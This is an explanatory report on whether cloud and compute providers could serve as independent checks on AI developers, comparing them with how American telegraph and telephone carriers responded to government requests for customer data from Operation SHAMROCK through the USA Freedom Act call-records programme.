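# Cloud and compute providers as independent checks on AI development

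## What would it mean for a cloud company to act as a check on AI development?

A compute provider rents out computing capacity from data centres full of specialised chips. Some of the leading AI developers own very few chips and train and run their models on a provider's machines. Because the provider can switch those machines off, researchers have proposed that it act as an outside check on dangerous AI development, which would mean noticing what a developer is doing and being able to stop it. Telegraph and telephone companies were once in a similar position. They held records of their subscribers' communications, and when governments asked for those records, some companies refused and many complied.

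### What a provider sells

A data centre supplies power, cooling, network connections and physical security to clusters of linked computers. Most of the chips that do AI work are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very large numbers of simple calculations at once. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), AI developers often rent these machines because data centres cost a great deal up front and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones. Working remotely, the customer reserves machines, loads its own software and data, and decides what to run, while the provider maintains the hardware and charges for its use.

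CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in AI chips, is a fair example of the business. Its customers generally sign "take-or-pay" contracts, which require them to pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, though some pay as they go. The take-or-pay contracts ran for about five years on average at the end of 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). At that date the company operated 43 data centres with over 850 megawatts of active power, up from 10 with about 70 megawatts two years earlier. It funded most of this growth with debt backed by its customers' contracts. If a provider in this position drops a large customer, it loses years of income and weakens the backing for its loans.

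AI developers use the machines for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model. In the first stage, which uses the most computing, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections until its output improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model, as when a person asks a chatbot to plan a trip. One request needs little computing compared with a training run, but a popular product handles many requests, and newer "reasoning" models use extra computation on each.

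AI developers use most of their rented computing power for work other than a single giant training run. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI hardware. Within research and development, experiments took more of the 2024 total than the final training runs did. CoreWeave also advertises that customers can move capacity between training and inference. A provider that watched only for big training runs would therefore miss much of what its customers do. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle cover inference too, since the same companies supply the machines for both.

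### Who the providers are, and why regulators look to them

The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are a handful of cloud companies led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Oracle also rents out most of its AI chips. Specialists such as CoreWeave form a second group. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, is a third, newer kind of supplier. It built data centres for its own models and now rents some of that capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

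These groups overlap. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents machines from specialist clouds and re-rents them to its own customers. The company that signs a contract with a developer may therefore not own the chips. Meta owns an enormous fleet of chips but has no cloud division, and it rents additional capacity from others. Among developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory work largely on their parent companies' machines, so they often have no outside provider to check them.

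Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Large blocks of compute are also hard to get. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that hourly GPU prices had risen by about 30% that year, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one whole SpaceX data centre and part of another. A large developer therefore cannot easily replace a supplier that turns it away. A smaller one might, because the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

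*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that four features make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable because tens of thousands of chips draw too much power to hide easily. It is excludable because a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold, whereas data and algorithms are much harder to keep from people. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, since few companies make the chips or run the large data centres. The paper adds that working through cloud providers is convenient for regulators. Each provider typically serves several AI developers and already knows which customers use the most compute, so a regulator can deal with fewer companies and leave small customers alone.

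Advocates of using cloud companies as a check acknowledge some of its limits. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth of the computation of models like GPT-4. Developers can also increasingly spread training over several sites. Once a capable model is available for anyone to download, users can run it outside the big clouds, and *Beyond Training* cites an argument that this makes control through cloud companies partly obsolete. Cloud companies seem to have more control over the largest projects than over copies of the models those projects have already produced.

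### Three positions between the state and the customer

An intermediary is a private company that stands between a public authority and the people or firms the authority wants to observe or regulate. A cloud company can be an intermediary in three ways.

A cloud company can protect a customer from the state. When officials want the customer's records, the company can insist on proper legal grounds or fight the demand in court. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls technology companies in this role "surveillance intermediaries", a term the Harvard Law Review took up in *Technology Developments in the Law* (2018). According to the review, Google received 16,823 government requests in a single six-month period, Twitter received 2,111, and each company produced at least some information for about 80% of them. In ordinary practice, then, the companies mostly cooperated, though the 80% rate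 does not show how many requests deserved a refusal or how much information the companies withheld when they complied.

A cloud company can police its customers on the public's behalf, which is the role most AI proposals give it. Heim and colleagues would have providers secure the models on their machines, record how much computing each customer uses, verify that customers do what they claim, and cut off those who break the rules. Know-your-customer schemes, which borrow from banking the duty to identify clients, also fall into this category. A provider might, for instance, ask a developer to prove that it has notified the government of a very large training run before giving it access to the machines. Airlines that check passengers' identities and banks that look for laundered money already do comparable work.

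The customer can also be the state itself. In September 2025, Microsoft switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report. As with a private developer, the provider has to judge its customer, but it cannot count on the authorities for support because they are the ones under suspicion. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* is pessimistic about companies in this role because government contracts often forbid the supplier to retain any data and much of the work is secret.

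The comparison with carriers applies differently to a cloud company that protects its customers than to one that inspects them on the public's behalf. Suppose a government agency wants to know how much computing a customer has used. A company protecting the customer would ask for a court order before releasing the figures, but withholding them could be misconduct for a company acting as the public's inspector, which might have to send them without being asked. So a carrier's refusal to open its records is no evidence that a cloud company would report a reckless developer.

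The incentives also reverse when a cloud company is checking a developer rather than resisting the state. Customers want their secrets protected, and Smith told employees that privacy protection creates business value. But a company that reports or expels a customer loses the income and may frighten off others. So the commercial interest that helps explain why companies resist the state is, if anything, a reason to expect them to be lenient with developers. Experienced lawyers and a habit of demanding reasons would probably help a provider do both jobs better, but having them doesn't determine whether it would want to restrain a developer.

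### Five conditions of an independent check

Whichever position it occupies, a company needs five things to serve as an independent check. These criteria are this report's own, not a legal test.

1. Knowledge. The company can see enough of the other party's conduct to recognise a problem: a provider that counts chip-hours can notice that a customer with a supposedly modest project has used enough for a very large training run.
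2. Power to act. It can stop the conduct, and stopping it makes a difference: closing an account achieves little if the developer resumes the same run with a competitor the next week.
3. Motive. It has a reason to act that outweighs the cost: a fine larger than the income from a five-year contract would be one.
4. Independence from the party it checks. It does not rely on that party or share its interests: Google's cloud division could hardly sit in neutral judgment on a training run by Google DeepMind.
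5. Answerability. Somebody can hold it to account for acting wrongly or for failing to act: a developer that loses its machines through a provider's error could appeal to a court with the power to restore them.

The Microsoft case shows how a company can meet some of these conditions and not others. Microsoft clearly had the power to disable the services, but it had much less ability to learn how they were being used. Because the company had promised its customers not to read their content, its review relied on financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, and Smith credited The Guardian with sources whose information Microsoft could not obtain itself. The promise protects customers' privacy, but it left Microsoft partly dependent on journalists when it had to investigate a customer.

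A cloud provider can see and control only what happens within its own business. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the use of providers' billing and usage records as highly feasible, but a provider's records do not cover machines that a developer owns or rents elsewhere. A customer that one provider refuses can divide its work among several others or take it to another country. A single conscientious company is therefore a much weaker check than a group of companies under common rules.

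A provider's independence has to be assessed separately for each position, because the party it would be checking changes. A provider with large defence contracts may be free to discipline a small AI developer but not the defence ministry. Investments and exclusive supply deals create the opposite problem by tying some of the largest providers to the developers they would have to check.

Discussions of stopping dangerous AI projects can easily overlook whether the cloud companies themselves are accountable. A few companies that can deny anyone an essential input have a great deal of power. Heim and colleagues, who favour using compute to govern AI, warn that central control of compute invites abuse by governments, regulators and companies, and they call for safeguards such as judicial review and public reporting.

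### Choice, legal duty and orders

A cloud company that refuses or cuts off a customer may be doing one of three different things, all of which Heim and colleagues mention in their discussion of enforcement. It may be applying, on its own initiative, safety rules it wrote into its terms of service. It may be obeying a law that forbids it to supply more than a certain amount of compute until the developer has shown that it took the required steps. Or it may be following a regulator's instruction to carry out a decision, such as denying the developer a licence.

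In the first case the check is voluntary. It can cover conduct that no legislature has addressed, but the company can abandon it at any time. Smith justified Microsoft's decision by saying "we decide what products and services to offer", and Microsoft could reverse the decision on the same grounds. A legal duty is more durable. It gives companies a reason to act when the market does not, and it also binds competitors, so a strict provider does not simply lose business to a lax one. However, it does not apply beyond the border, and companies subject to it may regard it mainly as an expense. CoreWeave tells investors that regulation raises its costs and may limit its ability to serve certain customers.

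A company that merely executes an order is not acting as a check in the sense of the five conditions, because another body has established the facts and made the judgment. One test is whether the outcome would have changed if the company had seen the matter differently. If not, the credit or blame belongs to whoever gave the order. Obeying orders can still have large effects. Samuel observes in *The New Writs of Assistance* that governments increasingly ask network companies for help with investigations and intelligence, and that this help hugely increases what the state could learn about anyone.

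The line between obeying and judging is not perfectly sharp, since a company under orders usually keeps some discretion. It may insist on the correct paperwork, read a demand narrowly, or hand over everything at the first telephone call. *Technology Developments in the Law* says that Rozenshtein's surveillance intermediaries can decide how easy or difficult government access will be, even where they cannot prevent it.

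## How did telegraph and telephone companies respond when the state asked for customers' data?

American carriers faced three large government demands for customers' data between 1945 and 2014, and enough documents are now public to show how they responded. In 1945 the Army wanted copies of international telegrams. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted phone calls, emails and call records. From 2006 a secret court ordered carriers to supply call records in bulk. The Army had no court order, and at first the NSA didn't either, so companies were free to refuse. Several did, though one gave in after three days.

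### Operation SHAMROCK, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram and gave military intelligence any foreign messages of interest. Their access was due to end with the war. On 18 August 1945 the Army sent two men to New York to ask the companies that carried most of this traffic for permission to keep photographing foreign governments' telegrams. The Senate Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976) quotes the Army's memoranda about the trip.

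An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" the Army's request. A vice president of Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the programme illegal. Army representatives went back to ITT on 21 August and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT's president gave in the same day, on condition that the Attorney General found the programme lawful, and RCA's president agreed on much the same terms.

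Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 prohibited anyone who transmitted a telegram from disclosing its contents or even its existence, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives were apparently willing to ignore that advice if the Attorney General would protect them. They also feared the telegraph workers' union, which often reported small breaches of the rules. Yet the programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, began within weeks, and the committee found no document showing that Attorney General Tom Clark had promised to protect them by then. An Army letter of March 1946 still described Western Union and RCA as in "precarious positions", because nobody had established that the operation was legal.

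By 1947 the companies wanted an assurance from the President as well. That December, Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to relax Section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department dropped it to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurance in 1949. The Church Committee found no sign that the companies ever asked again. Truman left office in January 1953, so the assurances had lapsed for the programme's last 22 years.

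Some companies handed over more than others. RCA Global, the RCA subsidiary that handled international traffic, rejected a plan to tap its cables as unworkable. It also refused to let its employees pick out the foreign telegrams, so it gave the Army tapes of all its international traffic for Army personnel to sort. ITT opened virtually all its international traffic. Western Union had its own staff operate the camera and supplied only the messages of certain foreign targets and everything sent to one country.

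These differences became important in the 1960s, when RCA and ITT began storing telegrams on magnetic tape. The NSA, which had inherited the programme in 1952, used computers to search this traffic for names on a "watch list", a search that had been impractical by hand. The list came to include Americans active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. Western Union's international business never used magnetic tape, so it never supplied any. In the programme's last two or three years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

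Neither RCA nor ITT knew that the programme had turned into surveillance of Americans. Senator Frank Church said at the Church Committee's public hearing that NSA officials could not recall ever telling the companies how the agency used the telegrams, or any company asking. In Washington, RCA and ITT staff thought they were helping the FBI. The companies could have stopped the programme at any time, but they made no effort to find out how the telegrams were being used.

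Western Union International came closest to reviewing its arrangement with the NSA. One executive remembered finding a microfilm machine on the transmission room floor in about 1965 and demanding that the NSA put its request in writing. He recalled that the agency then took the machine away. The NSA's papers date the discovery to February 1968 and do not mention a removal. According to those papers, a courier told the company that he worked for the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. In 1972 company officials discovered that the NSA was still copying all messages to one country, and they stopped it. A company can evidently forget such an agreement, leaving its managers unable to object until they discover it by accident.

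Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA said that the telegrams no longer yielded much and that the risk of exposure had grown. That month the Church Committee received CIA papers mentioning a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. L. Britt Snider, the investigator who pursued the lead, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the NSA stalled for months until a story in The New York Times forced it to talk.

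The committee then argued over whether to name the companies. Snider wanted to leave them out, arguing that they had cooperated for patriotic reasons and that exposure would bring lawsuits and discourage others from cooperating. The committee's chief counsel replied that the companies had owed their customers privacy. President Ford telephoned senators to object and sent his Attorney General to argue the case in person, but the committee voted to publish. Church read the names into the record on 6 November 1975, and customers sued the following year.

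### The requests after September 2001

Congress responded to such revelations in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised a programme that bypassed this court. The fullest account of how companies reacted is a classified draft that the NSA's inspector general wrote in March 2009. It leaked in June 2013, and the ACLU, a civil liberties group, has posted it online as *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013). The draft identifies the companies only by letters.

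| Company | Response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperated | Supplied phone and email content from October 2001 and call records from November 2001 |
| B | Cooperated | Supplied phone content from October 2001 and call records from February 2002 |
| C | Cooperated | Supplied phone content from October 2001 and selected call records for a few months from December 2002 |
| D (internet) | Cooperated a little | Supplied a small amount of email content between April and November 2003 |
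| E | Did not take part | Chief executive agreed in February 2002, but the general counsel eventually decided against it |
| F (internet) | Did not take part | Asked for a letter from the Attorney General and worried about its liability |
| G | Did not take part | General counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA withdrew its request to avoid telling more people |

Companies A and B contacted the NSA before the President had authorised anything, to ask how they could help. Company B had noticed odd patterns in domestic calls around the time of the attacks and offered its records. The agency had no authority to accept them and suggested that the company try the FBI. After the authorisation, agency staff told every company that taking part was voluntary. Companies A, B and C agreed. Together they could give the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the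 country, which was most of the phone traffic it wanted.

As in the 1940s, the companies wanted reassurance from senior officials. The NSA sent them 147 letters between October 2001 and December 2006. The early ones stated that the President had authorised the request and that the Attorney General agreed it was lawful. In June 2003 Company C asked for a written legal opinion from the Attorney General and an instruction to comply, and in August it received a letter to that effect. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the programme's bulk collection of internet metadata was illegal. The next letters cited the approval of the President's counsel instead of the Attorney General's. The President soon stopped that collection, but Companies A and B kept supplying call records.

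In May 2006, USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had been sharing the call records of tens of millions of customers with the NSA since shortly after the September 11 attacks, according to CBS News' *Why Qwest Hung Up On NSA*. These records list who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. AT&T would say only that it assisted the government in accordance with the law. BellSouth and Verizon denied giving the NSA their customers' records in bulk. beSpacific's *Database of Domestic Calls Compiled by NSA Without Complete Telecom Cooperation* reports that members of the congressional intelligence committees later confirmed that the NSA had a database of domestic call records, but some said fewer companies had cooperated than USA Today first reported.

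The inspector general's draft fits that correction, because it explains that the NSA did not approach local telephone companies, which would mostly have provided domestic calls. BellSouth was chiefly a local company. The Week's *3008 Selectors* guesses that Company A was AT&T and Company B was Verizon. AT&T's cooperation therefore seems very likely and BellSouth's doubtful, but the evidence about AT&T comes from anonymous sources and from matching letters to company names.

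### Qwest's refusal

Qwest, a Denver company with 14 million local customers in the West and Northwest, refused the NSA's request for customers' records. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority, according to a statement from his lawyer quoted by CBS News. The statement said that he learned the government had none and did not want to use any legal process, including the special court, and that he concluded handing over the records would break telecommunications privacy law. People familiar with the talks told reporters that Qwest's lawyers had suggested taking the proposal to that court, and that the agency declined because the court might not agree. Nacchio's successor, Richard Notebaert, ended the discussions in 2004. Qwest's refusal left only a partial gap in the database, since AT&T and Verizon also carried some calls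 in its territory.

Qwest may be Company E in the inspector general's draft, though this is a guess from geography and dates that the draft does not confirm. The NSA wanted Company E's call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, which was in Qwest's region, and the talks continued into 2003. If Qwest was Company E, Nacchio, who was still chief executive in February 2002, would have agreed to cooperate that month, and the credit for refusing would belong mainly to the general counsel.

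Nacchio later alleged that the government had punished Qwest. In court papers made public in October 2007, he described meeting the NSA on 27 February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, to discuss Groundbreaker, a contract to modernise the agency's computer systems. According to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007), he claimed that the agency also asked for customers' calling records, and that Qwest lost Groundbreaker and other government work after he declined. ABA Journal's *US Had Spy Program Before Sept. 11, Ex-CEO Says* put the alleged loss at hundreds of millions of dollars.

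Nacchio had a strong personal interest in this story. Prosecutors had charged him with insider trading, accusing him of selling $101 million of stock after learning privately that Qwest might miss its financial targets. He answered that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the difference.

The government's own filings, unsealed later that month, refuted Nacchio's claim of lost contracts, according to *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007). *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio*, on the legal blog emptywheel, reports that Qwest was one of more than a dozen "strategic vendors" to the group of companies that won Groundbreaker in July 2001. It adds that the testimony of James Payne, the Qwest executive who went to the meeting with Nacchio, conflicted with Nacchio's account. The lead prosecutor called Nacchio's version "a lie", according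 to emptywheel's *Did Nacchio Lie or Just Misunderstand* (2007), which also quotes an official who told The New York Times that the NSA had meant to single out only foreigners on Qwest's network.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. As emptywheel pointed out, the unsealed filing dated from February 2007, and Nacchio had since filed rebuttals. Being one of a dozen suppliers does not rule out losing something bigger. Payne also supported part of Nacchio's story. In a press account circulated under the title *NSA solicited illegal Qwest mass wiretaps right after Bush inauguration*, he remembered Nacchio calling the request "a legal issue" and indicating he might agree if the agency found a lawful way to do it. The blog's conclusion seems about right. It said the retaliation claim remained unclear, but nobody seemed to dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's lawyers considered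 illegal.

The courts never decided whether the NSA had retaliated. The trial judge kept the classified evidence from the jury, which convicted Nacchio of nineteen counts in April 2007. A year later an appeals panel ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness, as Judge McConnell explained in *United States v. Nacchio*. But the panel saw "no error in excluding the classified information", as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *So Much for Relying on Valleywag* (2008). The full appeals court then reversed the panel on the expert witness and upheld the conviction, as Judge Holmes recounted in a 2009 opinion.

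### Court orders under Section 215

In December 2005 The New York Times revealed part of the President's programme. One company in the programme then told the NSA that it would rather have a court compel it to supply call records than keep supplying them on the President's authority. The Justice Department sought an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court signed its first order for call records in bulk on 24 May 2006.

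According to the NSA's inspector general, the order gave the agency essentially the same authority as before, and the agency kept collecting the company's customer records without a break. The order did limit how many people could use the records and required more reporting to the Justice Department. By insisting on a court order, the company brought in some oversight and protected itself.

Judge Claire Eagan explained the orders in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013). A carrier had to deliver its call records daily for 90 days at a time. The records included phone numbers and the time and length of calls, but not customers' names, addresses or locations. The government only had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation. Eagan accepted that the entire collection was relevant,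 because analysts could not know in advance which calls involved terrorists.

She acknowledged that this was a low standard. To balance it, she relied on limits on how the NSA could search and share the records, and on the right of any company that received an order to challenge it before a judge, with appeals as far as the Supreme Court. The government's applications were one-sided proceedings, so only the carriers were in a position to argue against an order. In seven years none of them had filed a challenge, and she noted that no recipient of any Section 215 order ever had.

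That was accurate but incomplete. In 2009 Sprint's lawyers told the government that the programme might be illegal and prepared a lengthy challenge, according to a Washington Post article preserved on News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories. The Hill's *Revealed* reported that the court let the government show Sprint its legal reasoning and gave the company more time to file while the two sides talked, and that Sprint then dropped its objections. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) later called this a "robust interaction". i360Gov reported that Sprint had pressed for the release of the papers. Sprint made the government justify the programme to another group of lawyers but did not stop the collection.

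On 22 January 2014, a carrier finally petitioned the surveillance court to "vacate, modify, or reaffirm" its latest order in light of *Klayman v. Obama*. In that case, Judge Richard Leon of the federal district court in Washington had found five weeks earlier that bulk collection probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, although he suspended his ruling pending appeal. The published papers conceal the carrier's name, but The Washington Post identified it as Verizon, according to IVN.

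This challenge was mild. The carrier listed confirmation of the order among the outcomes it requested, and it kept delivering records while it waited. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 14-01 Opinion and Order* (2014), the carrier did not dispute that the order met the requirements of Section 215. It said it had never received the court's legal analysis and so could not tell whether the court had considered Leon's ruling. The court had considered the ruling and said so in its main order, but the government apparently did not show the carrier that document until after the carrier had filed its petition.

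Judge Rosemary Collyer gave the carrier one significant win by deciding that it could defend its customers' constitutional rights. Companies cannot usually go to court over someone else's rights, but she reasoned that Congress had allowed recipients to challenge an order on any legal ground and that the work of producing the records was enough of an injury.

Collyer then rejected the challenge itself. She held that *Smith v. Maryland* still applied. In that 1979 case, the Supreme Court decided that people have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they give a phone company by dialling. Leon had thought the modern programme too different from the surveillance in *Smith*, since it gathered years of records about nearly everyone and used powerful computers to analyse them. Collyer replied that what the government does with records after obtaining them does not affect whether obtaining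 them is a search. She added that constitutional privacy rights belong to individuals, so combining millions of people's records cannot create a right that none of them has alone. On 20 March 2014 she confirmed the order, which had eight days left to run. The Department of Justice later released the petition and the ruling with parts blacked out.

### How often the carriers were a check

Telegraph and telephone companies rarely stopped the state from getting customers' data. The Army and the NSA are known to have asked ten companies for voluntary help in 1945 and after 2001. Only three gave none, and in one of those cases the agency lost interest. Western Union International partly resisted by limiting what it gave and eventually withdrawing. After court orders replaced requests, the only known resistance in almost eight years was one threatened challenge and one actual challenge, and neither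 interrupted the supply of records.

The refusals all came when officials asked for voluntary help without a court order. This is partly a matter of definition, since a company can contest an order but cannot lawfully refuse it. But the lack of an order did not always lead a company to refuse. In 1945 the telegraph companies cooperated even though a statute prohibited disclosure and their lawyers had clearly advised against it. Qwest, unlike the telegraph companies, could send the NSA to a court for approval. It may also have helped that SHAMROCK had ended in public embarrassment. Snider, who stayed in government, observed that company lawyers became more involved afterwards and that agreements were put in writing. In 2008 Congress reduced the legal risk of cooperating again by giving companies immunity from lawsuits over the post-2001 programme.

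Companies asked for stronger official backing more often than they refused, and they usually got it through a cabinet secretary's promise, a letter from the Attorney General or a court order. These requests sometimes brought in another reviewer, but mostly they moved the legal risk from the company to the government without giving the customer any more protection.

All these counts depend on what leaks, lawsuits and investigations happen to have uncovered. According to the Church Committee, the telegraph companies decided from the start not to keep records of SHAMROCK. The NSA's file on the 1945 negotiations turned up only in March 1976, months after the committee had finished investigating, and Snider found the timing "highly suspicious". Without that file, nobody outside the government would have known that ITT initially refused.

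Secrecy has also made it hard for customers to find out whether their own carrier took part. When a Verizon Wireless customer sued over the bulk collection of phone records, the government argued that she had no evidence it had collected records from her carrier. In September 2015, EFF, the civil liberties group representing her, filed a government document and a court order showing that the government had done so (EFF, 2015).

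Quiet refusals are just as hard to detect, because a company that turns down a classified request usually cannot announce it. Sprint's objections stayed secret for about four years, and during that time no carrier appeared from the official record to have questioned the programme. Other companies may well have objected in secret too. In 2009 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had working relationships with more than 100 American companies, and the public knows how only a handful of them responded to its requests for help.

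## Did leaving call records with the carriers restrain the government?

In June 2015, two years after the bulk collection of call records became public, Congress prohibited it through the USA Freedom Act. The records stayed with the telephone companies, and the NSA could obtain them only by starting from a phone number that the surveillance court had approved. The new system began in November 2015, and the NSA suspended it a little over three years later. This system is the closest precedent for a checkpoint created by law at a private company. It restrained the government, since the NSA stopped receiving nearly everyone's records, but the restraint came mostly from the statute and the court because the carriers had very little say in what they handed over.

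### How a query worked

According to the NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016), the procedure began when an analyst learned that a suspected terrorist was using a particular phone number. That number became the "specific selection term" for the request. To get a continuing supply of call records, the government had to use a term that identified an individual, an account or a personal device, so it could no longer name a whole carrier or an area code. NSA lawyers reviewed the evidence, and the FBI then applied to the court through the Justice Department.

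The government had to show that the records were relevant to a terrorism investigation, as it had under the bulk orders. It also had to show a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a foreign power engaged in international terrorism, or with an agent of such a power. The NSA had used the same standard of suspicion for its bulk programme, but the Act required a judge to apply it to each number before any records left the carrier. In an emergency the Attorney General could approve a number first, but the government then had to apply to the court within seven days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court granted the first application on 30 November 2015, a day after the new rules took effect.

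An order lasted up to 180 days, and the court could renew it. The NSA sent the approved number to the carriers, which searched their files and returned the records of calls to and from it. This first set of records showed the target's direct contacts. The NSA then sent those contacts' numbers to the carriers and received a second set, covering the contacts' own calls. The Act did not allow a third set. The agency could also add direct contacts it had found in its other intelligence files, and it repeated the requests periodically to pick up new calls.

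When carriers delivered records, a copy went into the NSA's own database. Like the bulk records, these did not include names, locations or conversations. The agency had to promptly destroy anything it judged not to be foreign intelligence. It could keep the rest for up to five years, or longer if a record had supported an intelligence report.

The carrier had almost no discretion in this process. Under the U.S. Code's *Access to certain business records for foreign intelligence and international terrorism investigations* (2019), it had to produce the records promptly, in a form useful to the government, and keep the demand secret. The government paid the carrier's reasonable expenses, and the law protected the carrier from lawsuits. A carrier could challenge an order before a judge, but the judge could change or cancel the order only if it failed to meet the statute's requirements or was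 otherwise unlawful, so a carrier had to comply with a lawful order even if it thought the order excessive or pointless.

The carrier also could do little to check the numbers in the second round of requests. The judge had approved only the target's number, and the contacts' numbers needed no separate approval. If the NSA had found a contact in its own files or in another company's records, the carrier presumably could not confirm that the contact had ever spoken to the target.

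### How one number led to millions of records

ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* gives an example in which a target uses phone A, which is in contact with phones B and C. Those two phones are in contact with four more. Suppose each of the six connected pairs makes 500 calls, and each call produces two records, one for each side. The NSA then receives 6,000 records about seven phones from one order with one target.

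The number of phones a request reaches grows quickly when people have more contacts. If the target is in contact with *k* phones, and each of those with *k* others, the request reaches 1 + *k* + *k*² phones, assuming no contacts overlap. With 100 contacts each, that is 10,101 phones, 10,000 of which have had no direct contact with the target. At ten calls per pair and two records per call, the NSA would receive 202,000 records, compared with 2,000 without the second set.

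The actual totals were far larger:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Targets | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| Call records received | 151 million | 534 million | 434 million |

In 2017 the NSA received about 13 million records for each target. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, pointed out that the number of records had more than tripled in a year while the number of orders stayed the same. It took this as a sign that the reform might not be working as well as Congress had intended.

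These totals overstate how many people the programme affected. ODNI counted a record again each time the NSA received it, and the figures include foreign numbers and marketing calls. A business that phones thousands of people can add an enormous number of records if it has called the target. It is impossible to say how large the overstatement was, because the NSA had no technical means of counting the separate phone numbers and other identifiers it had collected until May 2018. The Act required the government to report that count, which would have been the best measure of how far the collection had narrowed, but the public did not have it for most of the programme's life.

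Analysts could also search the delivered records without going back to the carriers, which had no say in these searches. The NSA estimated that analysts used 22,360 search terms associated with Americans in 2016 and 164,682 in 2018. Those figures are probably too high as well, because analysts ran batches of terms through several databases at once and some of the terms were not phone identifiers.

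### Bad data and few results

In early 2018, NSA analysts noticed irregularities in the data from the carriers. Some were records the agency had no authority to receive. The NSA could not separate these from the rest, so on 23 May 2018 it began deleting every call record it had collected under the Act since 2015. ODNI reported that the cause of this particular problem had been fixed, and the NSA sent its approved numbers to the carriers again.

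Two-step collection makes errors like these more serious. Carriers create call records for their own business purposes, and a wrong number in one might have little effect on a phone bill. But if the NSA mistakes that number for a contact of the target, it may then request the calls of someone with no connection to the case. The NSA acknowledged in 2016 that it played no role in ensuring that the carriers' records were accurate. It did have to check that the records it received fell within the court's order, but for more than two years this check failed to prevent a problem so extensive that the agency had to discard all the records.

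Faulty data appeared again after the deletion, and the NSA suspended the programme in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, put the programme's total cost at more than $100 million. The legal power behind the programme has since lapsed. The U.S. Code section *Access to Certain Business Records for Foreign Intelligence Purposes* now contains an older provision, which covers businesses such as storage facilities and vehicle rental companies.

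The programme produced very little intelligence for that money. According to the Board, the NSA wrote 15 reports that drew wholly or partly on the call records. One followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, and two followed the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The others concerned people with suspected terrorist ties. The FBI found that 11 of the 15 repeated information already in its files, and that two more contained information it had also obtained by other legal means. Only two contained information that was new to the FBI. It opened a foreign intelligence investigation based on one, and used the other to vet a person before deciding to take no further action.

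The NSA called the total of 15 reports "extremely low" and told the Board that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands from a programme of similar length and cost. The Board's chairman, Adam Klein, gave a lower range of hundreds or thousands in a separate statement.

Board members disagreed about whether to assess the programme's constitutionality. The majority concluded that it was constitutional, relying on *Smith v. Maryland*, as the Board had unanimously done for the bulk programme in 2014. Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc questioned the "utility of a constitutional analysis" when the Board had limited time and the programme was suspended, publicly debated and already supervised by the surveillance court. The majority answered that Congress might renew the law and that programmes like this one might never reach an ordinary court.

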